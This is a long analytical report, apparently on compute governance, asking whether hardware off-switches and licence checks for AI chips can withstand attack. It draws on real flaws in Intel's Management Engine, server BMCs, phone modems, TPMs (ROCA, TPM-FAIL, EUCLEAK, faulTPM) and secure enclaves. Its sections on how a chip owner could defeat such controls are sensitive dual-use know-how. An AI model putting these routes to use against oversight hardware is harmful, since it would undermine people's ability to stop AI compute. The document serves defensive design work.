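Even with the setting on, the ME had to run its earliest start-up code, which contained the flaw that Ermolov and Goryachy had reported to Intel in June. A computer with most of the ME disabled therefore still needed the November update.

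This history suggests that some governments would ask to exempt their own AI chips from an off-switch, as Intel's customers did with the ME. If the manufacturer provided the exemption through a hidden setting on every chip, other owners might find it. Intel left its setting out of the public documentation, but outsiders found it by reading the company's configuration files, without breaking any cryptography. Issuing long licences to exempt governments would be safer, because it would not require a second mode on everyone's chips.

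The ME also had a crude off-switch, which was supposed to shut the computer down after 30 minutes if somebody tampered with the ME's firmware. In 2016, volunteers on the me_cleaner project found that they could delete much of the firmware and leave the ME in an error state in which the shutdown never happened. The switch failed because it relied on a working ME to give the shutdown command.

A guarantee processor could avoid this problem if the AI chip needed its continuing approval to run. Disabling the guarantee processor would then stop the AI chip. Intel required the ME only at start-up, and the computer kept working when most of the ME's functions stopped afterwards.

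### Server controllers

The conference slides *Lights Out* (2026) describe a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) as a separate machine with its own memory, storage, Linux operating system and user accounts. The BMC starts before the server does and keeps running after the server shuts down, and only cutting the mains power stops it.

In AI data centres, BMCs also monitor the temperature and power use of GPUs. An attacker who controls the BMCs might be able to block an operator's remote shutdown command, or send their own.

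In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in BMC firmware from AMI. It let an attacker who could reach the controller over a network gain full administrative access without a password. AMI gave it the maximum severity score of 10, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*. The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild* lists affected servers from Asus, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and several other makers.

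On 25 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence that attackers were actively using it (CISA, 2025). Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the manufacturers' fixes or other protections, or stop using the product, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*. The catalogue also includes the 2017 AMT flaw, but this was the first BMC flaw listed, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

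Eclypsium warns that an attacker could install lasting malware, damage hardware by raising its voltage, or restart servers endlessly. If the attack spread through a management network, thousands of machines could keep restarting until someone reached them in person. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to emphasise the worst case. But it had also reported serious flaws in the same AMI firmware in 2022 and 2023, including an earlier flaw that let attackers bypass the login.

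Nvidia's security team found similar problems when it examined a BMC firmware package common in modern data centres. It identified 18 vulnerabilities and, without seeing the source code, built working exploits for nine of them.

Researchers and manufacturers disclosed many more BMC flaws in 2026:

- In June, Supermicro warned that someone with administrator privileges could permanently compromise the BMC on some of its boards. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* credits the discovery to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips.
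- In July, researchers at Lava found 36,872 server-management interfaces on the public internet. Of these, 24,650 would reveal data derived from a password before anyone logged in, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026).
- In August, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that its scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet.
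- In September, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a post for runZero, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, including one that bypasses the login.

In 2026, Cisco also released updates to repair its server controller. A flaw in the function for changing passwords could give an attacker administrator access, according to *Critical authentication vulnerability discovered in Cisco Server Management module*.

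The flaw that Lava measured has been public since 2013. It comes from the specification for IPMI, a standard for managing servers remotely, so a manufacturer can follow the standard and still ship the flaw. This is a problem for flexHEG's idea of using guarantee processors from three manufacturers, because all three would have to accept the same licence format and would share any error in it.

The OpenBMC case similarly shows the limits of publishing the code. OpenBMC is open source, so anyone could have looked for the flaws, but the flaws still reached a finished product. Outsiders have a better chance of finding mistakes in published code than they had with the early ME, but someone still has to look.

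These figures don't measure how many AI servers are at risk. A careful operator keeps BMCs on a private network, and most of the exposed ones may belong to smaller organisations. But an owner who wanted to evade an off-switch would already have access to that network.

### What separation changes

A separate processor does remove some ways to attack a licence check. An operating system's administrator cannot simply rewrite the ME's memory, and a flaw like Sinkclose does not by itself give an attacker control of the ME. Ermolov and Goryachy tried to swap the ME's firmware for a different version after the signature check, but Intel had anticipated this and the attempt failed.

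But the ME was never fully separate. The 2009 attack went through main memory that the ME shared with the computer, the 2017 attack through a shared flash chip, and the 2019 flaw through the chipset's internal connections. A guarantee processor could have its own memory and storage inside the sealed enclosure, which would rule out attacks closely resembling the first two. It would still need a connection to the AI chip and, like a phone modem, some way to accept messages from outside.

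A separate processor also gives attackers a new target. In their talk *Intel AMT Stealth Breakthrough*, summarised on InfoconDB, Embedi researchers called the ME "a tempting target" because it has wide powers and is independent of the main processor. Some of the AMT and BMC flaws let a stranger take over a machine through the network, which supports Nvidia's warning that outsiders could misuse a built-in control. Most of the flaws in the ME's firmware and boot ROM required access that an owner already has, so they are more relevant to whether an owner could escape the control.

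The risk therefore depends on what the extra processor is allowed to do. A guarantee processor that could only withhold permission to run might let an intruder stop the AI chip, but not read its data or install malware on the server. FlexHEG's version could also inspect and encrypt everything passing in and out of the chip, which would make it more useful for checking treaty compliance but also more valuable to an attacker.

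## Can a closed processor safely take messages from outside? Phone modems

A guarantee processor has to read licences that arrive from outside, however well its enclosure isolates it. Phones have contained a closed processor with a similar task for decades. This baseband processor, which runs the modem, connects the phone to the mobile network, handles calls and texts, and switches between base stations as the user travels. A separate main processor runs Android or iOS.

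### Why a modem reads messages from strangers

A phone has to exchange messages with a base station to find out who runs it, so the baseband must interpret some messages before it can check whether they are genuine. *SoK* (Carnot and Francillon, 2026), a survey of baseband security, explains that an attacker needs only a laptop and a software-defined radio to set up a fake base station. On 2G networks, the phone never checks the network's identity. Operators first deployed 2G in 1991, most basebands still support it, and the UK does not plan to finish phasing it out until 2033. An attacker can jam newer networks to force a phone onto an older one.

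The messages are also complicated. The standards that define them fill many documents written in ordinary language, and manufacturers sometimes interpret these standards differently. A baseband that supports every generation from 2G to 5G needs a lot of code, and Samsung's firmware can contain more than 90,000 functions. Manufacturers mostly write this code in C and C++, which do not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory set aside for a message. An attacker can use such an error to run code on the baseband.

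Six companies make 99% of basebands, so one mistake can affect phones from many brands. Outsiders have trouble finding these mistakes because the firmware is secret and runs on undocumented hardware.

### A fake network for $1,500

Nobody had publicly shown how to run code on a phone's baseband processor over the air until 2010. *Baseband Attacks* (Weinmann, 2012) describes attacks on Apple's iPhone 4 and the HTC Dream, an early Android phone. The attacker had to be near the phone with about $1,500 worth of equipment, but the phone's user didn't have to do anything. As a demonstration, Weinmann made the phones answer incoming calls by themselves.

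According to Weinmann, engineers wrote the code when imitating a mobile network was too expensive for most attackers, so they checked incoming messages only loosely. The most common mistake was a missing length check. In the flaws on both phones, the standard set a fixed length for a value, but the message field carrying it could specify any length. The firmware reserved space for the standard length and then copied as much data as the message specified.

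The first iPhone, from 2007, had the same flaw as the iPhone 4, so the flaw was about three years old when Apple fixed it in late 2010. Qualcomm corrected its own code and sent updates to phone makers. In December 2010, Weinmann found that new firmware for another HTC phone included the check that had been missing.

Owners had been attacking basebands for longer than that. Mobile operators sold phones cheaply on condition that they worked only on the operator's network, and the baseband firmware enforced this lock. People removed it by exploiting missing checks at start-up, faulty update routines and, later, errors in how the baseband handled commands from the main processor. A network lock resembles a licence check, since both use a separate processor to restrict the device's owner. Owners got past the lock through the part of the device they controlled, even though they stood to gain only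 a free choice of operator.

### From a nearby radio to a phone number

Black Hat's *Scaling Up Baseband Attacks* (2012) summarises a talk in which Weinmann attacked part of the baseband over an internet connection. Many people had assumed that baseband attackers had to be close to their target.

The most serious published case is from March 2023, when Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, reported eighteen flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems (Willis 2023). Four of them let an attacker who knew only the phone number take over the modem through the internet, with no action by the user. The other fourteen required a malicious network operator or local access to the device. The affected products probably included Samsung's S22 series and many of its cheaper phones, several Vivo series, Google's Pixel 6 and 7, and cars with a particular Exynos chip.

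Google fixed all four severe flaws in its March 2023 update for Pixel phones, within a few months of the team's reports to Samsung. Other manufacturers released fixes on their own schedules. In the meantime, users could protect themselves by turning off Wi-Fi calling and calls over 4G, although some operators did not let them. Project Zero normally publishes details after a set time, but it withheld them for the four severe flaws because skilled attackers could have built a working exploit quickly. Four of the lesser flaws had already passed its 90-day deadline.

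These problems continued with 5G. In 2021, *Over The Air Baseband Exploit Gaining Remote Code Execution On 5G Smartphones* showed that researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab could still fully compromise a 5G modem by radio. In December 2023, ASSET Group (2023), a team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, disclosed 14 flaws called 5Ghoul, ten of which affected 5G modems from Qualcomm and MediaTek. iTnews Asia's *Singapore researchers discover new vulnerabilities impacting 5G phones* reports more than 700 affected smartphone models from 24 brands.

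An attacker could exploit 5Ghoul by imitating a legitimate base station. *New 5Ghoul attack impact 5G Commercial Products with Qualcomm, MediaTek chip*, an advisory from Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, lists lost connections and a forced return to older networks among the effects, but not takeover of the modem. Qualcomm told SUTD that it had given phone makers its patches in August 2023, four months before the disclosure. MediaTek published its list of affected chips three days before the disclosure.

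Later research moved to parts of the firmware that few people had tested. *LLFuzz* (Hoang, Oh and colleagues, 2025) tested the lower layers of the 4G protocol, which divide data into packets and reassemble it. The researchers sent malformed packets to 15 basebands from five vendors and found nine new memory errors. Encryption never covers the headers in these layers, so some of the attacks worked even after the phone and the network had authenticated each other. The researchers later raised their count to 11 flaws, of which vendors had patched seven. The other four remained secret because the patches were late. The published flaws affected more than 90 Qualcomm and 80 MediaTek chipsets.

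Attackers have also used baseband flaws against real targets. Google's *Pixel's Proactive Approach to Security* (2024) links these flaws to the delivery of the commercial spyware Predator. It adds that exploit dealers often pay relatively little for baseband attacks, which suggests that usable flaws may be plentiful. In September 2026, Google patched a Pixel modem flaw that hackers were already exploiting, according to *Вы ничего не нажимали?* (Antipov, 2026). *Смартфоны Google Pixel можно было взломать по-тихому* (Dexter, 2026) reported that the attack needed no call, link or app.

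### When the modem falls but the phone does not

An attacker who controls a phone's modem does not necessarily control the rest of the phone. On most of the chipsets Weinmann considered, the modem handled sound, so an attacker could listen through the microphone. The attacker could also place calls or send expensive texts. But the user's photos and passwords were on the main processor's side.

How well the phone's main processor is protected from the modem depends on how the phone maker connects them. In some of the designs Weinmann describes, both processors share one memory, and the modem can read and change all of it. An attacker who compromises the modem can then compromise the phone, however secure its operating system is. In other designs, each processor has its own memory and they exchange messages through a narrow channel. The attacker then needs a second flaw, in the software at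 the other end of the channel.

A 2026 case shows what happens without that barrier. In March, the security firm SSD Secure Disclosure published a way to run code on modems from the Chinese chip maker Unisoc. In August, it published a second stage that went from the modem to the core of Android. Infosecurity Magazine's *UNISOC Modem Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via Video Calls* attributes the second stage to a lack of isolation between the modem's memory and Android's. The affected phones include the Xiaomi Redmi A5 and the Motorola E13. SC Media's *New Unisoc modem flaw allows Android kernel access* (2026) adds the Realme C33, on which the researchers demonstrated the attack.

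The attacker had to control a private 4G network, and the victim had to answer a video call. These conditions are much harder to meet than knowing a phone number, but there was no fix in August. According to The Hacker News' *Unisoc VoLTE Video Call Exploit Chain Can Give Attackers Full Android Kernel*, SSD had tried to reach Unisoc by email and LinkedIn and received no reply to either disclosure.

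The number of attacks that separation has stopped is hard to estimate, because attackers who fail to get beyond the modem rarely publish their failures. The four severe Exynos flaws gave control of only the modem, so an attacker still had to find a way from there into the rest of the phone. Predator's makers evidently found one. Apple now uses its own modem. Arnold's *Security Analysis of Apple's C1 Baseband* describes how it exchanges data with the main processor over PCIe, a standard link between components. But Carnot and Francillon found little independent research on how secure Apple's modems are.

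Separation would help an off-switch less than it helps a phone. If the owner of an AI chip takes control of the processor that reads the licence, the owner can run the chip without approval, even if the attack spreads no further. Separation would still help against an outsider who used a malicious licence to break in and steal the AI model or its data.

### What the defences have achieved

The most detailed published account of attempts to harden modems is Google's *Hardening cellular basebands in Android* (2023). It recommends two kinds of check, which the compiler (the program that turns source code into firmware) can add automatically. One stops the firmware when it tries to read or write outside certain blocks of memory. The other stops it when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. These checks slow the modem down. Google had reduced the slowdown to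 less than 1% in its audio and video software, but warned that even a small one could matter elsewhere, and suggested that manufacturers might leave the checks out of the most time-critical radio code.

The Pixel 9, released in 2024, combined these checks with three others, including one that restarts the modem if the firmware departs from its permitted sequence of steps. Google says the five together significantly increase resistance to attack, but gives no measurements. In its 2023 post, Google conceded that the two original checks address "only the lowest hanging fruit".

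A check of this kind often turns an attempted takeover into a crash. A phone can usually recover by restarting its modem, which took 10 to 15 seconds in Hoang and colleagues' tests. If a licence checker crashed, the chip would get no new allowance until the checker recovered. That is safe for an authority that wants to stop the chip, but an outsider who could keep sending bad messages might be able to shut down a lawful owner's data centre.

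Memory-safe programming languages prevent many of these errors. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes the Pixel 10 as the first Pixel with such code in its modem. The new code, written in Rust, reads replies from DNS, the internet's address system, which modern networks use even for call forwarding. It takes up 371 kilobytes, while the modem has tens of megabytes of code. If the total is at least 20 megabytes, Google has replaced less than 2% of it. Google accepts that critical errors may remain in the rest. The Rust code also depends on more than 30 outside software packages, which somebody has to keep checking.

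Another defence is sandboxing, which divides the firmware into compartments with limited powers, so that an error in one does not expose the others. Weinmann recommended this in 2012, but noted that manufacturers would have to redesign their firmware. There is little public evidence about how well it works inside modems. The Pixel flaw of September 2026 shows that attackers can still find a way into Pixel modems after Google has spent years hardening them. It does not prove that Google's defences are useless, because older Pixels have fewer of them.

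### A licence can be much simpler

The strongest reason to expect better from an off-switch is that a licence can be far simpler than a mobile protocol. In the exchange Petrie proposes, the chip already has the nonce it sent, so the reply could be just a signature, which is always 64 bytes in several common schemes. The chip could read exactly 64 bytes, check the signature and accept or reject the licence. The reply would need no length field, so the firmware could not repeat the mistake behind both of Weinmann's examples, which was copying as many bytes as the message announced without checking that length.

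Keeping messages short is not enough to make them safe. Hoang and colleagues crashed a Samsung modem with a one-byte packet, a Qualcomm modem with two bytes and a MediaTek modem with five. The two-byte packet indicated that another field would follow, but had no room for one. In October 2026, a researcher published an exploit that used an eight-byte text message to trigger a flaw in Android's telephone software. According to *Android SMS of Death* (2026), Android converted a length value in the message into a negative number without checking it. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *This 'SMS of Death' exploit can remotely crash unpatched Android phones* that the message crashed the software that runs calls and mobile data, and that the user did not have to open it. Google had fixed the flaw for Android 14 to 17, but not for versions 12 and 13.

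A licence format should therefore have no optional parts, and the chip should reject anything that is too short or too long. A modem has to interpret many messages before it can authenticate the sender, but a licence checker could verify the signature first and ignore any message that failed. Someone without the authority's key could then attack only the code or circuit that verifies signatures, which would still need to be correct. Carnot and Francillon describe basebands that accepted messages they should have rejected for lack of valid authentication. Attackers could use such errors to send false texts or change the phone's clock. Changing the clock would matter if a licence expired on a particular date, but Petrie's usage allowance does not depend on the date.

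A modem's response also depends on what has happened earlier in the connection. One of the MediaTek errors that Hoang and colleagues found appeared at only one stage of connecting to the network, although other stages used similar packets. A simple licence checker would have few stages, perhaps only waiting for a licence and checking it, so its designers could test every transition between them. They might also be able to prove mathematically that the circuit accepts only valid signatures. A similar proof would be impractical for firmware with 90,000 functions.

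Unlike most people who attack phones, the owner of an AI chip would have unlimited private access to the input. Hoang and colleagues could send at most 220 test messages a minute by radio. Researchers who run a copy of the firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, can work 100 to 10,000 times faster, according to Carnot and Francillon. Security could not depend on keeping malformed messages away from the checker, because the owner would deliver all of the checker's messages.

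The more designers give the processor to do, the more it resembles a modem. RAND's licence also carries a serial number, a device number and an amount of computing, but these can all have fixed lengths. The flexHEG processor would have to accept firmware updates, which are larger and more varied, and rules that several governments had signed. If the processor also contacted the authority over the internet itself, it would need networking code of the kind Google is now rewriting in the Pixel modem. The owner's ordinary server could instead contact the authority and pass on only the licence, which the server could not forge.

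## Does a small certified chip do better? Trusted Platform Modules

Supporters of a guarantee processor expect a small chip built only for security to be much harder to break than a phone modem or Intel's Management Engine. Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) offer a way to test this. Computer makers have put them in PCs and servers since the 2000s, and outside laboratories have certified many of them.

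### What a TPM stores and measures

A TPM's most sensitive private keys are meant never to leave the chip. The TPM signs and decrypts with them on request, so that even someone who controls the operating system cannot copy them. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes two of these keys. The manufacturer installs a permanent endorsement key, which identifies the chip. A storage root key encrypts other keys that don't fit on the chip, so that the computer can keep them on an ordinary disk.

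The TPM also records what happens at start-up, in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. Before each piece of firmware runs, the computer calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The TPM then hashes this together with the register's old value and stores the result. Only a reset of the TPM clears the registers (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, *faulTPM*, 2023), so malicious code cannot remove its own trace.

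A TPM can also "seal" a secret, which means releasing it only if the registers hold the expected values. Microsoft's BitLocker relies on this by default to withhold a disk's key from a computer that has started with altered software. An off-switch could similarly seal a key that an AI chip needs to start.

A discrete TPM is a separate chip that has some physical protection and connects to the processor through wires on the circuit board. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on an existing security processor, such as Intel's Management Engine or the AMD Secure Processor. It has no exposed wires, but it is only as secure as the processor it runs on.

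### What a certificate covers

The main international standard for certifying these products is Common Criteria. The manufacturer describes the product's security functions in a document, a laboratory tests the product against it, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that certification can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, which some economists blame for weak evaluations.

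Drawing on his work as an evaluator, Patel (2026) explains in *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* that a certificate does not mean a product has no flaws. It covers only one version of the product in one configuration, so it does not extend to the next software version. This creates a problem for CNAS's proposal that AI chips refuse to run old firmware. Each forced update would replace a certified version with an uncertified one, unless the laboratory checked the update first, which would delay the fix.

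Evaluators test whether a product refuses what it should refuse, which is the most important test for an off-switch. Patel describes giving devices deliberately invalid certificates, which some devices accept. But on an encrypted connection, the evidence may not show why a device refused. A chip might reject a forged licence in the laboratory because of an unrelated error and accept a better forgery later. Patel's account reflects one person's experience at one laboratory and gives no failure rates.

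### Keys that anyone could calculate

The attack called ROCA exploited weak mathematics. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues showed that a library from the German chip maker Infineon generated weak keys for RSA, a common signature and encryption method. An RSA private key consists of two large secret primes, and the public key contains their product. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Finding random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's library built each prime *p* from a formula, probably to save time:

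*p* = *b* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

*M* is a fixed, known number, and only *a* and *b* vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long, but *b* has only 37 bits and *a* has 62. The formula can therefore produce at most 2⁹⁹ different values, out of a possible 2²⁵⁶.

An attacker needed only the public key and did not have to touch the chip or connect to it. Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking a 1024-bit key would cost at most $76 in rented computing and a 2048-bit key at most $40,305, with average costs half as high. They broke randomly chosen 1024-bit keys, but extrapolated the cost for 2048-bit keys from examples they had selected as easy.

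Infineon had introduced the code by 2012, so the flaw was at least five years old. The library was in products certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the US standard that Petrie and Aarne cite in favour of sealed enclosures. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable TPMs in 10 of the 41 laptop models they checked. An attacker who broke a TPM's endorsement key could pass off a fake TPM as genuine, and one who broke the storage root key could get the keys the TPM had encrypted.

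Estonia had the most visible repair. In a sample of about 130,000 citizens, 55% had vulnerable keys on their identity cards. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) counts 800,000 affected cards, out of at least a billion affected chips worldwide. Estonia learned of the flaw from the researchers, not from the vendor or the international warning system. State officials had found no evidence of identity theft by mid-November 2017, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017).

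The government suspended the affected certificates and let people renew them from any computer with a card reader. Cardholders had until 31 March 2018 to update, according to the University of Tartu. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* describes a move to elliptic-curve keys, which use different mathematics. The Estonian Information System Authority says the country would have suffered much more if the cards had had only one cryptographic library.

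Other products were harder to repair because their code was in read-only memory. Nemec and colleagues expected some organisations to replace whole laptops, although CRoCS's *Public disclosure* reports that Microsoft, HP, Lenovo and others had released software updates. An AI chip with a second signature method already built in might recover as Estonia's cards did, provided its owner could not refuse the switch to that method.

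### Signatures that give away the key

Sound mathematics can still leak a key if the chip performs it carelessly. In ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve signature method, the chip chooses a new secret number *k* for each signature. An attacker who learns *k* for one signature can calculate the private key *d*:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *n*

Here *r* and *s* are the signature, *h* is the message's hash and *n* is a published constant. (Cryptographers also call *k* a nonce, but it must stay secret, unlike the nonce in a licence request.) An attacker needs only a few bits of *k* from each of many signatures.

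In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) found that some TPMs signed faster when *k* began with zeros. They recovered the key from Intel's firmware TPM in under two minutes, after timing about 1,300 signatures. Recovering the key from a discrete STMicroelectronics TPM took fewer than 40,000 signatures. They also attacked a server that used Intel's TPM to identify itself on a private network. They recovered its key without any access to the machine, by timing 45,000 connections from another computer on a quiet local network.

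The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate. The TPM requirements explicitly included protection against timing attacks, so such attacks were within the laboratory's remit. Intel traced its own leak to an outdated version of a cryptographic library and released a fix in November 2019, nine months after the researchers' report. STMicroelectronics had a corrected chip within four months.

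*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a similar leak in Infineon's chips that went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 certification evaluations. The time taken by one step of the signature depended on *k*. Infineon had multiplied *k* by a random number to hide it, but that number was too short. Roche measured the chip's electromagnetic signals with equipment that cost about €10,000. He needed a few minutes with the opened device and about a day of calculation.

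Roche extracted keys from a smart card and from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. He argued from the signals that Infineon's TPMs have the same flaw, but did not extract a key from one. Infineon had a working patch about three months after he reported the flaw, but most devices already sold cannot receive it. YubiKeys sold with the new firmware are safe, but older ones will stay vulnerable.

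The official severity score was only 4.9 out of 10, according to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. A low score makes sense for YubiKey users, since a thief has to take the device and open it, but an AI chip's owner would already have the chip. The attack also takes less skill once somebody has published a method. Roche's project took two years, with long pauses. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group began trying to reproduce the attack within months of its publication.

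### Attacks through the wires and the power supply

A TPM can also fail through its connections. Jacob and colleagues describe how Winter and Dietrich used fairly inexpensive equipment to read the data passing between a discrete TPM and the processor. With BitLocker's default setting, this data includes the secret that unlocks the disk. Other researchers short-circuited a TPM's pins to corrupt its start-up record. Patel mentions a certified PIN-entry device that failed in much the same way after somebody cut a small hole in its case and hooked a paperclip onto an internal line.

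These attacks work even when the TPM's cryptography has no mistakes. If a separate licence checker sent the AI chip a simple "approved" signal, the owner could disconnect the checker and imitate the signal. To prevent this, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest pairing the two chips cryptographically, and flexHEG puts both in a sealed enclosure.

A firmware TPM avoids exposed wires, but *faulTPM* shows what can happen when the processor it runs on is compromised. When an AMD computer starts, the Secure Processor's boot ROM reads a public key from a flash chip on the circuit board and compares the key's hash with a fixed value. The key then determines which firmware the processor will accept. Jacob and colleagues disturbed the processor's voltage during this comparison, using a method that members of the team had earlier helped develop for AMD's server chips. The boot ROM accepted their key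 instead of AMD's, so they could run their own firmware and extract everything the TPM stored.

The parts cost less than $200, and after some practice the researchers needed two to three hours with each new machine. They succeeded on all three systems they listed, which had Zen 2 or Zen 3 processors. Zen 2 went on sale in 2019, four years before they published. No update can fully repair these processors, because the fix requires changes to the hardware or the boot ROM. Intel had already added circuits to its management processor to detect such disturbances.

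The stolen secret is different on every processor, so an attacker has to repeat the work on each one. Supporters want this property in an off-switch, but here it adds little to the attacker's costs. At two and a half hours each, 10,000 processors would take 25,000 hours. If a technician cost $100 an hour, that would be $2.5 million, or $250 per processor. The attacker in Petrie's analysis can afford $100,000 per chip. Ansari's argument that states cannot work on thousands of chips one at a time applies much less to an attack like this one than to delicate circuit editing.

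### A check that holds no secret

Most of these attacks stole a secret from the chip. The main version of Petrie's security block would have no secret to steal, because it holds only a public key and, as Roche points out, checking a signature requires no secret. Designs that rely on attestation are more exposed, because the chip needs its own private key. Petrie's alternative block would also be exposed, because it stores 10,000 secret bits that it shares with the authority.

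A signature check can go wrong even when it involves no secret, as it did when AMD's boot ROM accepted the wrong key. Roche notes that developers may leave protections against fault injection out of signature checking, because it handles no secrets and the protections slow it down. Leaving them out of an off-switch would be a serious mistake, and a designer could make it unknowingly by reusing a well-tested signature circuit from a smart card.

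Petrie's block also depends on random nonces, and evaluators may struggle to check where the randomness comes from. Patel reports that the source is often in a component licensed from another company that will not document it. The finished firmware may also prevent evaluators from reading the source's raw output. Petrie's suggestion of combining several sources would help, but someone would still have to test each one.

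A flaw like ROCA could also occur in the equipment that generates the authority's own keys. If it did, an owner could calculate the authority's private key from the permanent public key in every AI chip and sign unlimited licences. Breaking a 2048-bit ROCA key costs about $40,000, so an attack at that cost would come to about $4 per chip for an owner with 10,000 chips. Nemec and colleagues recommend generating keys with two or more independent implementations, so that one faulty library cannot compromise the key.

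### How small chips compare with large firmware

| Case | Mathematics | Implementation | Connection to the rest of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Formula produced weak keys | No further error needed | Not needed, since the public key was enough |
| TPM-FAIL | Sound | Signing time revealed part of a secret | Let an attacker time signatures, even over a network |
| Reading a TPM's wires | Sound | No error needed | Exposed secrets in transit |
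| faulTPM | Sound | Key check failed when the voltage changed | Gave access to the power supply and flash chip |
| EUCLEAK | Sound | Signing time revealed part of a secret | Not needed, since the chip gave off signals |

Small chips do have some advantages. None of these cases resembles the Intel login that needed no password, and EUCLEAK took an experienced specialist a lot of work. In 2023, Jacob and colleagues extracted everything from AMD's firmware TPM, and they knew of no attack that had done the same to a discrete TPM. Roche advises people to keep using a device with the EUCLEAK flaw rather than switch to one without a security chip.

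However, many of the obstacles protect only against strangers. A data-centre owner already possesses the chip, and needing a few hours of work and €10,000 of equipment would not stop them. ROCA did not require possession of the chip, and TPM-FAIL worked over a network.

Small security chips also appear to have fewer published flaws than large firmware, but that does not establish how much safer they are. Janovsky and colleagues collected records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates and automatically matched the certified products to known vulnerabilities. Chips and smart cards differed significantly from other certified products, and some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This suggests that certification has some value, though the correlation does not prove that the requirements made the products safer.

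A count of flaws also gives ROCA, which affected perhaps a billion chips, the same weight as a mistake in a single product. Until 2024, it would have left out EUCLEAK. A fair comparison would have to account for the hours skilled people had spent examining each kind of product, which vulnerability databases do not record.

Secrecy makes the comparison harder still. Infineon did not publish its RSA library and supplied it without source code even for certification. Nemec and colleagues complain that certification rewards secrecy, because a product scores better if its design is hard for attackers to obtain. They argue that secrecy delays the discovery of flaws, so more faulty devices are in use when someone finds one. Baker and colleagues want AI chips to have dedicated security hardware with open-source, thoroughly vetted designs, but they list developing it as an unsolved research problem.

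## Does protection survive an attacker who holds the machine? Secure enclaves

A TPM can hide a key from a computer's owner, but the program that uses the key still runs where the owner can change it. Secure enclaves are supposed to protect the program too. Cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing". A hospital, for example, could rent a server to process medical records that the cloud company's staff cannot read. In an off-switch, the protected program would be the licence check, and the attacker would be the owner of the data centre. Ansari complains that policy papers invoke enclaves without asking which attackers they could withstand.

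### What the products protect

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor never receive, and it blocks other software from changing that memory. For attestation, it signs a hash of the enclave's initial code with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A customer sends data only if the hash matches the program they wanted to run.

| Product | What it protects | Typical use |
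|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one application | Handling keys and other small secrets |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) | Cloud servers |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Cloud servers |
| Arm TrustZone | A small second operating system beside the main one | Payments and film copy protection on phones |
| Apple's Secure Enclave | A separate processor inside Apple's chips | Passcodes, fingerprints and encryption keys |
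| Nvidia confidential computing | A GPU's work for a protected virtual machine | AI models in the cloud |

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX, the oldest of the server products, in favour of TDX. The server products run whatever code the customer chooses. TrustZone and Apple's Secure Enclave run code that the phone's maker has approved, and some of that code restricts the phone's owner, so these two are closer in purpose to an off-switch. However, much of their security depends on the phone's start-up lock.

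None of these products guarantees that the protected program will run. On a server, the hypervisor decides when each virtual machine gets processor time and can shut one down at any moment. This is useful for company and data-centre switches, because an operator can stop an AI model inside an enclave without being able to see what it is doing. But an owner could also leave a licence check switched off, so the AI chip would have to require the enclave's continuing approval, as it would with a guarantee processor.

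### Attacks through software alone

Two academic teams published Foreshadow, the most damaging early attack on SGX, in August 2018, about three years after SGX went on sale. To save time, a processor works ahead and may use data before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the processor discards the result, but traces stay in its cache. An attacker who controlled the operating system could use these traces to read an enclave's memory, including SGX's attestation keys. Intel released microcode updates and gave patched machines new attestation keys.

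ÆPIC Leak, from August 2022, exploited a processor component that handles interrupts. The component returned leftover data from the cache, including some that belonged to enclaves, and the attack did not depend on speculative execution. An administrator could extract SGX attestation keys within seconds. The flaw affected processor designs that Intel had sold since 2019, and Intel again issued updates.

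Foreshadow and ÆPIC only read data, whereas Plundervolt (December 2019) changed what an enclave computed. Researchers in Birmingham, Graz and Leuven found that an administrator could lower the processor's voltage through a software interface meant for tuning speed and power use. The resulting errors inside the enclave revealed keys and could corrupt a program's memory. Injecting physical faults normally requires opening the machine, but Plundervolt did it with software running on the machine itself. Intel's update let computer makers disable the interface, and attestation reports show whether they have done so.

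In 2017, a team at Columbia University used a similar method to make TrustZone on an Android phone accept code they had signed with their own key. An operating licence would depend on the same kind of signature check, so the phone result is more worrying for an off-switch than Plundervolt's stolen keys.

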